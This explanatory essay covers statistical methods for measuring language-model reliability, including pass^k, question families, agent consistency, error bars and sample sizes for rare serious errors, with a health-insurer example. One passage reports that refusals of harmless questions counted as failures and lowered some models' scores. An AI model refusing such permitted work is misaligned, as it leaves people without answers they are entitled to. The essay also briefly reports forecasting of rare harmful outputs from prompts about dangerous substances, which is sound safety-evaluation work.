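$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick *k* of the *n* runs. Suppose the assistant answers a question correctly in 5 of 6 runs, and *k* is 4. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six runs, and only 5 of them leave out the wrong answer, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Every choice of four runs includes at least three correct ones, so pass@4 is 100%. When *k* is 1, both measures equal the ordinary accuracy of 5/6, or 83%.

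The shortcut of calculating (5/6)⁴, which gives 48%, overestimates pass^4 on average. If an assistant answers at random and is right half the time, its true pass^4 is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. Over many tests of six runs each, the shortcut averages about 13%, while the sampling formula averages exactly 6.25%.

A pass^k score means little unless *k* is reported, because every additional run is another chance to fail. Two suppliers may both advertise "90% reliability" when one required four correct runs and the other required sixteen.

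### Building the families in *Humanity's First Exam*

Kelly and colleagues, a team at Google, wanted to know how reliably models answer questions that most people find easy. They started from social media posts that showed new models making elementary mistakes. They then sorted a pilot set of 500 prompts into 23 basic skills, such as counting objects or putting a list in order, and wrote new questions for each skill.

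A question had to be easy to explain, solvable without special knowledge, and surprising for a leading model to fail, and at least one of five models had to fail it at least once in four runs. The researchers found 321 such questions and tried to write four variants of each by renaming things, reordering clauses or altering a picture. At least one of seven models had to fail each variant. They couldn't write four such variants for six of the questions, which left 315 families. In one family, a prompt asks for the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign, and another asks for the colours of the vowels in a phrase.

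Four people then answered each original question with pen and paper, without calculators, search engines or AI, and got 80.3% right. The researchers removed 64 families because fewer than three of the four people had solved the original question. They removed another 115, nearly half of the rest, after an audit for ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers and variants that no longer matched the original task. They then dropped one variant from each remaining family. The finished test has 136 families of four prompts each, or 544 prompts, of which 316 include a picture.

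People were right 90.8% of the time on the original questions that were kept, and typically took about a minute. The researchers had removed every question that two or more people failed, which raised this figure. Nobody was given the variants or asked the same question twice, so there is no human result to compare with the models' scores for repeated success. If a person's errors were independent, someone who is right 90.8% of the time would get four such questions in a row right only 68% of the time.

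### Eighteen models, six runs per prompt

Each of the 18 models answered every prompt six times, without search or other tools. To score a whole family, Kelly and colleagues multiply the pass^4 scores of its four prompts, which estimates the chance that 16 runs, four per prompt, are all correct. If a model gets three prompts right all six times and the fourth five times, it is correct on 23 of 24 runs, or 96%, but its family score is 1 × 1 × 1 × ⅓, or 33%.

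| Model | Single run correct | All four runs on a prompt correct | All 16 runs in a family correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
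| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models averaged 85.8% on whole families. Small differences in accuracy become large ones when every run has to succeed. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single runs and 29.4 points behind on whole families.

Each of the top five models had at least one correct run in every family of four prompts. Kelly and colleagues infer that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of underlying ability. That seems too generous, because a model that always solves three prompts in a family and never solves the fourth also meets this condition, even though there is no evidence that it can solve the fourth.

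The scoring also treats a refusal as a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of runs, and its family score would rise from 63.0% to 67.4% if refusals and a few technical failures counted as correct. This scoring is reasonable for harmless questions about letters and mugs. For the health insurer, "I don't know" is much less harmful than a false "covered", so the insurer should also calculate the share of families in which no run contains a serious error.

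Requiring 16 correct runs also magnifies grading errors. If a grader wrongly rejected 0.3% of good answers at random, a perfect model would fail nearly 5% of the families. In this test, Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers and Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed the failures. The review flagged about 0.3% of all runs as failed answers that may have been correct. Most of these probably came from weaker models, which had far more failures to review.

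### How failures cluster

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread at random over all runs, the chance of 16 correct runs would be 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%. The actual figure was 92.4%, so its failures must cluster. If the model instead got each prompt either always right or always wrong, and failures on different prompts were independent, the expected family score would be 0.978⁴, or about 91.5%, very close to the actual figure. Nearly all the clustering is therefore on individual prompts. The model failed about 11 of the 544 prompts almost every time and got nearly all the others right every time.

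When GPT-6.2 Astra gets a prompt wrong, the chance that three more tries all fail is about 95%. For GPT-6.2 Sol, a related model with almost the same accuracy, it is about 59%. These figures are the probability of four failures in a row divided by the probability of one failure, based on the published scores. GPT-6.2 Sol is slightly more likely than GPT-6.2 Astra to get a prompt right at least once in four runs (98.4% against 97.9%), but less likely to get it right every time. So although failures across all 18 models split roughly evenly between constant and occasional, the split differs greatly between products.

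A failure on one prompt was only a weak sign that the same model would fail the others in its family. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on whole families, and would have scored 77.4% if failures on the four prompts had been independent. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one prompt. The original question was the worst of the four in about a quarter of failing families, as expected by chance. A test of only the original questions would have missed most of these failures.

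So the health insurer can't assume that an assistant that is right about knee scans will also be right about hip scans. This gives some support to Schneier and Sanders's claim that model errors don't cluster around topics, at least within a group of near-identical tasks.

Different models often failed the same prompt. At least two models failed in 122 of the families, and in 83 of these a single prompt accounted for at least half of the failed runs. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt. That prompt failed in 78 of 108 runs, while the other three prompts together had 11 failures. The researchers had checked this family by hand and found the reference answers sound. An insurer that asks a second company's model to confirm an answer will therefore catch fewer errors than it would if the two models failed independently.

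### Pictures, reasoning effort and human difficulty

Most wrong answers came from misreading pictures. The top nine models scored between 83% and 97% on families without pictures and between 64% and 89% on families with them. Misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture caused 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting objects caused 23%. Many were near misses, such as a count that was off by one. A model judge assigned these causes, and a second judge agreed in 84% of cases.

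Developers let users choose how much a model reasons before it answers. Switching GPT-6.2 Astra to its low setting reduced its family score from 92.4% to 74.3%, but the share of prompts it solved at least once in four runs stayed at 97.9%. More reasoning removed most of its occasional failures but not its constant ones. Raising the effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high improved its family score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. If a company tests an assistant at the high setting and then uses the low one to save money, its customers get a different product from the one it tested.

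Across 19 skills, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would be a complete reversal of the order of difficulty. How the researchers chose questions may explain part of this. Each question had to make some model fail, so in areas where models are strong, the researchers may have had to write more intricate questions, which would also have been harder for people. But even within the final set, questions that were harder for people were not harder for the models, which averaged 89% on questions that all four people had solved and 93% on those that one person had missed.

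The scores also don't measure error rates in everyday use, because the exam's questions were selected. A model that fails one in 1,000 ordinary questions could fail one in 20 from a set built from questions that earlier models got wrong. The exam is useful for comparing models and showing how their failures are distributed. To find out how often its assistant will fail, the insurer needs to test it on questions from its own members.

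### Twelve measures of an agent's reliability

An agent can reach the right result in different ways, and some are riskier or more expensive than others. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure more than whether a task succeeds. They use twelve measures in four groups:

| Dimension | What they measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and need similar time and money |
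| Robustness | How much accuracy remains after technical faults, changes in data formats, or rewording of the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination (whether confidence is higher on tasks that succeed), and the Brier score, which combines the two |
| Safety | How many tasks involve no broken rule, and how serious the violations are when they occur |

The researchers used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require steps such as searching the web and reading files. The other benchmark consisted of the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that remained after an audit removed the faulty ones. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. The researchers then reworded each task in five ways that imitated a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. In other trials, they made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%, or renamed fields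 and changed date formats. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was on a scale from 0 to 100.

Their measure of consistent outcomes, for a task that succeeds in a share *p* of runs, is

$$C = (2p-1)^2.$$

An agent that succeeds in 4 of 5 runs has *p* = 0.8 and scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. An agent that succeeds in 3 of 5 scores 0.04, and one that succeeds in all 5 scores 1. The score falls quickly because it depends on how often two runs agree. With *p* = 0.8, two independent runs both succeed 64% of the time and both fail 4% of the time, so they agree 68% of the time. Doubling 0.68 and subtracting 1 gives 0.36. An agent whose runs agree half the time scores 0.

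An early preprint of the paper contained a different formula. With five runs, that formula gives any mixture of successes and failures a score of −0.25, so four successes score the same as three. Readers pointed out the mistake, and Rabanser and colleagues corrected the calculation for the version they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026.

An agent that fails all five times has *p* = 0 and also scores a perfect 1. On Princeton University's *Consistency on GAIA*, a public results page, twelve agents have outcome scores between 0.52 and 0.72. The agent with the highest score completes 20.0% of the tasks, while one that completes 71.5% scores 0.70. The first agent is consistent mainly because it fails so often. Assistant A would also score 1 if it gave the same wrong deadline every time, so the measure is useful only when read together with accuracy.

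Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, possibly because a more capable model has more ways to approach a task. Most agents recovered well from technical faults, but the results varied much more when the researchers reworded the instructions. Rewording did more damage on GAIA than on τ-bench. On GAIA, a slight misreading can lead an agent to run completely different web searches, whereas the airline system in τ-bench offers only a few valid actions.

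Stated confidence often did little to help find individual errors. An assistant that says "70% sure" about every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but a clerk still can't tell which answers to check. Discrimination, which is how well confidence scores separate successes from failures, had improved only on τ-bench, unlike calibration. Even there, only the scores from Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 helped much. The health insurer should check discrimination before deciding to send only low-confidence answers to a clerk.

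These results come from two benchmarks, and each agent used a single set of tools and instructions on each benchmark. Setting the temperature to 0 removes a source of variation, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use if they run at a higher temperature.

### Stable accuracy with changing answers

A model's accuracy can stay almost the same when a tester changes the prompts, even though many of its answers change. If 50 answers go from right to wrong and another 50 from wrong to right, accuracy is unchanged. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, call this prompt multiplicity. They studied 16 openly available models, from GPT-J (2021) to Llama 3 (2024), on eight sets of factual questions.

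The questions were multiple-choice or in a similar format, and the researchers took the option that the model rated most probable as its answer. Random sampling therefore played no part, and any change came from the prompt. On most benchmarks, they changed only the order of the answer options or of the worked examples before the question. They then used two measures:

- Ambiguity is the share of questions on which at least two versions of the prompt lead to different answers.
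- Self-consistency is the probability that two randomly chosen versions of a question lead to the same answer. Ganesh and colleagues count an answer as stable if this is at least 0.8.

If nine of ten versions of a question lead to one answer and the tenth to another, the question counts as ambiguous, but its self-consistency is about 0.8 and the answer is still stable. Unlike self-consistency, ambiguity can only rise as the tester tries more versions, so a high figure may partly reflect a thorough test.

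On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct were both about 35% accurate, and their accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point between versions of the prompt. But Llama2-13B-Chat changed its answer on 61% of questions, and Llama3-8B-Instruct on 31%. Both models were close to guessing on hard questions, so these percentages are probably much too high for current models. Counting changed answers is still useful for current models, because comparing accuracy alone can miss this kind of difference.

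Most errors on TruthfulQA, which is about popular misconceptions, were stable, while many more on Med-HALT changed with the prompt. Ganesh and colleagues point out that unstable answers confuse people and let them pick the version they like, whereas stable errors spread the same misinformation to everyone.

They also tested four methods meant to detect hallucinations from a model's uncertainty, using three benchmarks. The methods' average scores for stable and unstable answers differed by a statistically significant amount in 11 of the 12 combinations of method and benchmark. For right and wrong answers, the difference was significant in only six. Their conclusion that such methods detect consistency and not correctness is therefore a little too strong, but the methods are clearly better at detecting consistency.

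When Ganesh and colleagues added a search of Wikipedia, more answers became consistently correct, but some errors that had been stable began to change with the wording because different wordings led the software to fetch different documents. The search worked by matching words, a method that may be especially sensitive to rewording. If the health insurer's software searches in this way, "knee scan" and "MRI" may lead it to different pages of the plan. The tester should record which page the software fetched in each run, so that the insurer knows whether to fix the search or the model.

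### Whether better models will solve the problem

If models keep improving, the insurer might skip repeated tests and wait for the next model, because a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers will keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. The point about harder benchmarks is weak for a company with a fixed job, because members' questions about knee scans don't become harder when researchers write a harder test.

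The evidence from the two projects seems to conflict. In the 24 months of model releases that Rabanser and colleagues studied, up to May 2026, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. On *Humanity's First Exam*, however, scores rose steeply between successive models within 2026. The last two columns of this table follow from the scores that Kelly and colleagues published:

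| Model | Single run correct | All 16 runs in a family correct | If right once, right three more times | If wrong once, wrong three more times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.2% | 54.2% | 94% | 66% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 98% | 63% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | over 99% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.3% | 47.3% | 94% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 96% | 66% |
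| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 94% | 71% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 98% | 71% |

The table leaves out GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 because they were among the models the researchers used to find questions that models fail. This selection lowers their scores, so including them would exaggerate the progress since. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were not in that group, although they may share some weaknesses with closely related models that were. Even if selection explains some of the improvement, it can't easily explain the rise from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, since both came out after the researchers finished collecting questions.

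In each line of models, a right answer became more likely to stay right, which supports the people who expect better models to help. Wrong answers showed no consistent trend. Errors by GPT-6.2 Astra are far more likely to persist than those by GPT-6 Astra, while errors by Claude Opus 5.5 persist less often than those by Claude Opus 5. The insurer therefore can't tell from accuracy alone whether a second attempt would expose the remaining errors.

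The two projects also studied different tasks. Each question in *Humanity's First Exam* requires one short answer, but an agent has to get many steps right in a row. If an agent succeeds at each step 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes a 20-step task 82% of the time and has a consistency score of only 0.40. If it succeeds at each step 99.9% of the time, it completes the task 98% of the time and scores 0.92. Better performance on simple questions may therefore make agents more consistent, but only once each step is extremely reliable.

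The consistency score can also stay the same while an agent's accuracy improves through the middle of the scale. An agent that goes from one success in five to four in five on every task scores 0.36 both before and after. We should therefore expect outcome consistency to rise slowly while agents still fail many tasks, and slow gains don't show that it will stay low once failures become rare. The formula doesn't explain the slow progress on Princeton's other measures, such as how well confidence separates success from failure on GAIA.

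The Princeton result is good evidence that, up to May 2026, higher accuracy did not automatically make agents dependable. It doesn't show how the much stronger models of late 2026 would do on the same tasks. The results of Kelly and colleagues are good evidence that newer models more often succeed on every attempt at short, simple questions. They also show why a buyer can't rely on a model's release date or price. Gemini 4 Neon, Google's middle model, scored higher on whole families than the flagship Gemini 4 Carbon, though the difference was within the margin of error. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored higher than the larger Claude Opus 5.5, largely because Opus refused more often.

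## How many test questions are enough

If the health insurer's assistant makes one serious error in every 1,000 answers, a test of 500 questions will probably find none, because the chance of 500 answers in a row without a serious error is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. An assistant that makes one in every 10,000 would usually show none either, so the insurer needs more questions to tell the two apart. How many it needs depends on how rare the errors are, how alike the questions are, and how much risk of a wrong verdict it will accept.

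### The zero-failure rule

Let *p* be the share of answers that contain a serious error. If the questions are independent, the chance that *n* answers contain no serious error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The insurer wants a test that an assistant right at the limit would pass no more than 5% of the time, so

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For a limit of 1 in 1,000, *n* is 2,995, and for 1 in 10,000 it is 29,956. Dividing 3 by the limit gives approximately the same number. If the insurer wants an assistant whose error rate is at the limit to pass only 1% of the time, it needs 4,603 questions instead of 2,995 for the 1 in 1,000 limit.

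Statisticians say that 2,995 answers without an error support an error rate below 1 in 1,000 "at 95% confidence". This means that an assistant with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would fail the test 95 times out of 100. The chance that an assistant which passes is below that limit also depends on how good such assistants usually are, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what someone with no prior opinion should expect after a clean test, meaning one with no serious errors. They measured tests in hours of operation, but the same arithmetic applies to questions. After *n* clean answers, the chance that the next *m* are also clean is *n*/(*n* + *m*), so another clean run of the same length has a 50% chance. After 2,995 clean answers, the chance of a whole month (20,000 answers) without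 a serious error is 2,995/22,995, or 13%. A serious error in the first month is therefore no sign that the test was flawed.

The rule also assumes that the grader notices every serious error. The insurer needs 3,328 questions if the grader misses one in ten of these errors, and about 6,000 if the grader misses half. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Feng and colleagues on correcting for an imperfect model judge when certifying that a failure rate is below a limit.

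### How often good assistants fail

A test that allows no errors often fails good systems. An assistant that makes one serious error in 2,000 answers, half the rate the insurer allows, would pass a 2,995-question test only 22% of the time. The insurer can make the test fairer by asking more questions and allowing a few errors. With 10,000 questions, it can allow up to four. If it allowed five, an assistant at the limit would pass nearly 7% of the time.

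| True rate of serious errors | 2,995 questions, no errors | 10,000 questions, up to 4 errors | 19,500 questions, up to 12 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (the limit) | 5% | 3% | 5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | 44% | 81% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 55% | 95% | over 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | over 99% | over 99% |

An assistant whose error rate is half the limit will pass about four times in five only if the insurer asks nearly as many questions as its members ask in a month. A developer who wants to pass the small test reliably should aim for an error rate far below the limit.

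The insurer must fix the number of questions and the number of allowed errors in advance. Suppose it finds one error in 2,995 questions and then extends the test to 4,750, where one error would have been acceptable if it had planned that length from the start. An assistant whose error rate is exactly at the limit now has two chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. If the insurer instead repeats the 2,995-question test with new questions until the assistant passes, the same assistant has a 14% chance of passing within three attempts.

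Fixing the error and carrying on has a similar problem. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make a system. They think confidence in a repair can come only from running the system for a long time afterwards without a failure. An engineer who changes the assistant's instructions to correct one answer about knee scans may also have changed its answers about hips, so the count should start again.

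### Variants of one question

The zero-failure rule counts independent questions. Four variants of a question about knee scans tell the insurer less than four unrelated questions, because an assistant that misreads the clause on scans may get all four wrong. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If questions come in groups of *m*, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results in the same group, then

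$$\text{effective number of questions} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

When ρ is 0, variants are as good as new questions. When ρ is 1, the model gets all the questions in a group right or all of them wrong, so each group counts as one question.

*Humanity's First Exam* groups its prompts in families of four. Kelly and colleagues measured correlations within families of 0.09 to 0.20 for the 12 models that did best on it. The design effect is then between 1.27 and 1.6, so 3,000 questions in families of four are worth about 1,900 to 2,400 independent ones. To match 2,995 independent questions, the insurer would need about 3,800 to 4,800 questions in such families.

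The insurer's errors may be more strongly correlated than these figures suggest. Kelly and colleagues measured failures of any kind on short puzzles, and rare serious errors could cluster more tightly. If the software fetches last year's plan, it will answer every question about a changed benefit incorrectly, however the member words it. Questions from members with the same plan would then belong to one group, even if they are about different treatments.

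The correlation varies widely between benchmarks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated the uncertainty of Anthropic models' scores with and without allowing for groups. On DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, the correct figure, which allows for groups, was three times the naive one. This implies a correlation of roughly 0.5, so DROP's 9,622 questions are worth only about 1,000 independent ones. The same calculation gives a correlation of about 0.3 for MGSM, which puts the same school mathematics problems in several languages, and about 0.1 for RACE-H, another reading test.

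Repeated runs of the same prompt also form groups. The 2,400 answers in the insurer's earlier plan come from 100 families. If each family either always fails or never fails, the answers count as only 100 questions. A clean result would then support only the claim that fewer than 3% of families contain a serious error. To show that errors are rare, the insurer needs many more families.

### Error bars for a score

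For ordinary accuracy, the insurer needs an estimate with a margin of error. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary if the tester drew a new set of questions. With independent questions marked right or wrong and an observed accuracy *a*, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

The 95% error bar extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. An assistant that gets 90% of 1,000 questions right has a standard error of 0.95 percentage points, so its error bar runs from about 88.1% to 91.9%. Halving the error bar takes four times as many questions. This formula is unsuitable for very rare errors. If a test finds no serious errors, the formula gives an error bar of zero, which wrongly implies certainty, so testers should use the zero-failure rule instead.

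The width of the error bar should also depend on what the score is meant to show. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the institute's February 2026 publication AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which covers the larger population of similar questions. Two models may differ clearly on the first measure but not on the second. The insurer needs generalized accuracy, because next month's members will ask new questions.

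Running each question several times narrows the error bar only up to a point, because repetition reduces the uncertainty from the model's changing answers but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Two runs per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, six runs cut it by five-ninths, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. Asking six times as many different questions, once each, would cut it by five-sixths.

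Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to make scores steadier, because that changes what the test measures. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between one-third and 1 across the questions. Its average accuracy is 67%. At temperature 0 it always picks the more likely answer, and its accuracy becomes 75%.

Many published scores still have no error bars, according to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for calculating them. Those that exist may be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical testing software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small; at 50%, the error bar should be twice as wide.

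### Comparing two assistants

When two assistants answer the same questions, the tester should compare them question by question. Suppose the insurer puts 1,000 questions to its present assistant, which gets 50 wrong, and to a new version, which gets 35 wrong. If the tester treats the scores as separate results, the difference is 1.5 percentage points with an error bar from −0.3 to 3.3, so the new version might be no better. But suppose 28 of the wrong answers are to the same questions, so that the present assistant alone fails 22 and the new one alone fails 7. Comparing question by question then lowers the standard error of the difference from 0.90 to 0.54 points and narrows the error bar to about 0.4 to 2.6, so the improvement is probably real. The error shrinks because some questions are hard for both assistants, and the paired comparison removes the effect of that shared difficulty.

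Miller gives a formula for planning such a comparison. Under assumptions that Miller calls fictional but reasonable, a test needs 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points. Detecting a difference a third as large takes nine times as many questions, so a one-point difference would take about 8,700. In another of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions, each run once, can reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more. Running each question ten times lowers this to about 7.5 points.

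An insurer that compares six suppliers makes 15 pairwise comparisons. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm and they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 54%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's method to any number of models and applies it to six models on 1,497 shared questions. The paper concludes that ranking one model above another requires both pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons.

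### Limits found in aircraft and cars

Test flights can't establish that software meets aviation's target for catastrophic errors. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), who worked at NASA, calculated how long testing would take for flight software allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Starting from the same formula as the zero-failure rule, they found that waiting for a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

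Repairing faults as they appear does not solve this problem, because the most common faults appear first and each later repair improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from the testing of a command and control system. The average time to the next failure was about 289 units of running time after the 40th failure and about 1,054 after the 130th. Reliability improved less than fourfold between those points, although the amount of testing grew nearly twelvefold.

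In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the zero-failure rule to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. The insurer would need about 96,000 questions to estimate an error rate of 1 in 1,000 with the same precision.

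More common failures take less testing. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a few million failure-free miles could show that rates of injuries and crashes are acceptable. The insurer's limit of 1 failure in 1,000 answers allows fairly common failures by these standards, so it can still be tested under the classic results, although they show that sampling alone can't prove an assistant never makes some catastrophic mistake. Even showing the 99.999% success rate that the Princeton researchers suggested for some autonomous agents would take nearly 300,000 tasks without a failure.

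### What carries over to language models

Butler and Finelli assume that the chance of failure on each input is constant, and note that the problem gets harder if it is not. A language model's failure rate may stay constant for a while, but a supplier's update, a new search tool or a change in the standing instructions can alter it overnight. Correct answers from before the change are then weak evidence about the system that members are using. Separately, the test questions must resemble real ones.

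Ordinary software gives the same answer to the same input, so all the randomness in these calculations comes from which inputs arrive. A language model's answer to the same input can also vary from run to run. The zero-failure rule still holds if the tester draws questions at random and runs each one once, because *p* is then the failure rate averaged over both questions and runs.

A language model that receives questions slowly has an advantage over flight software in testing. Flight software handles ten or more inputs every second, so failures that are extremely rare per input still add up over a flight. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testing could establish very high reliability for a system that receives inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. The insurer's assistant gets about one question every two minutes, but a computer can send it thousands in parallel.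 Butler and Finelli add that someone must also determine whether each output is correct, which often takes much longer than producing it. This is the main constraint for the insurer, because grading 29,956 answers at a minute each would take a clerk about 500 hours.

Engineers also draw confidence from sources other than testing, such as a simple design or a long record with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini show that a short record justifies little confidence. If a method has succeeded in all *n* previous attempts and nothing else is known, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A supplier whose last five models all met the insurer's limit therefore has a 6 in 7 (86%) chance of meeting it again. Even this figure assumes that the next model is similar to the last five, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between pieces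 of software.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A test usually records only whether an answer was good or bad. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimate the chance that each prompt produces the unwanted behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. A prompt that looks safe in a single run may fail once in 200 runs.

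The researchers extrapolate from how the worst prompt's failure probability rises with the number of prompts. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts fails with a probability of 10⁻³ and the worst of 1,000 with a probability of 10⁻². The exponent has shrunk in magnitude from 3 to 2, or to two-thirds of its previous value. The researchers assume that every further tenfold increase in prompts shrinks it by the same factor, to 1.33 and then 0.89. The forecast failure probability is then about 5% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and about 13% for the worst of 100,000. In practice, they fit a line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test.

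They tried this on Claude models from 2024, using prompts that asked how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts. Underestimates are the dangerous kind of error because they give developers false confidence.

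A forecast that could be off by a factor of ten is good enough for a warning but too imprecise for a pass mark. If the forecast for the insurer's assistant were 20 serious errors a month, the true number could be as low as 2 or as high as 200. Jones and colleagues also assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, and they checked forecasts for at most a thousand times as many prompts as they tested. The ten highest values can depend on which prompts happen to be in the test set.

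The method is also likely to work badly when a model's errors are constant, as most of GPT-6.2 Astra's were on *Humanity's First Exam*, because a test would then contain few near misses from which to extrapolate. It suits assistants that get the same question wrong in some runs but not others, and for these the insurer needs many runs per question. For one experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 prompts. Grading that many answers is possible only if software can do it, for instance by checking for "covered" or "not covered".

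### Models of question difficulty

Statistical models can also get more out of each answer by estimating how hard each question is. NIST recommends considering a family of them called generalized linear mixed models. In the simplest version, each language model has an ability and each question a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between them:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})} = \text{ability} - \text{difficulty}.$$

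The software estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, treating the questions as a sample from a larger population. NIST tried this with 22 models on three benchmarks. Its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averages, but with narrower error bars. The gain in precision depends on extra assumptions, some of which the tester can check against the data.

The statistical models also show differences that an average doesn't. A group of language models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning tasks. On word problems about simple tables, they were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. When they judged whether arguments were valid, the questions were closer in difficulty, but answers to the same question varied more between runs. The insurer would look for topics with frequent errors in the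 first case and might try asking each question several times in the second. If a question's estimated difficulty is unusually high, its reference answer may be wrong.

Estimates of difficulty can reduce the number of tasks needed to compare agents. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) proposes testing new agents only on tasks solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts, because a task that every agent solves, or that none solves, doesn't help rank them. Across the agent benchmarks studied, this cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% while largely preserving the rankings. Even when the agents used unfamiliar software, the best selection methods ranked about nine in ten pairs of agents correctly. The agents' actual scores were much harder to predict from the smaller set.

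The insurer could use such a set to shortlist suppliers, but not to check its limit on serious errors. Dropping the easy questions removes most of what members ask, including questions where a rare error would do harm unnoticed. If an assistant makes no serious errors in the test, there is no data on serious errors to fit a model of difficulty to, so any very low rate estimated with the model depends mostly on its assumptions.

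### Testing where failures are likely

The insurer can also use fewer questions by leaving out those that can't produce a serious error. Only questions about coverage can, and a limit of 1 serious error in 1,000 answers overall amounts to 1 in 300 answers about coverage, so the zero-failure rule requires 898 coverage questions. A random sample of 2,995 questions of all kinds would contain about the same number, and the other 2,100 or so would add nothing. This works only if the other questions really can't produce a serious error, so the insurer should read some of those answers too. For example, an assistant asked for a clinic's opening hours might add that the visit is covered.

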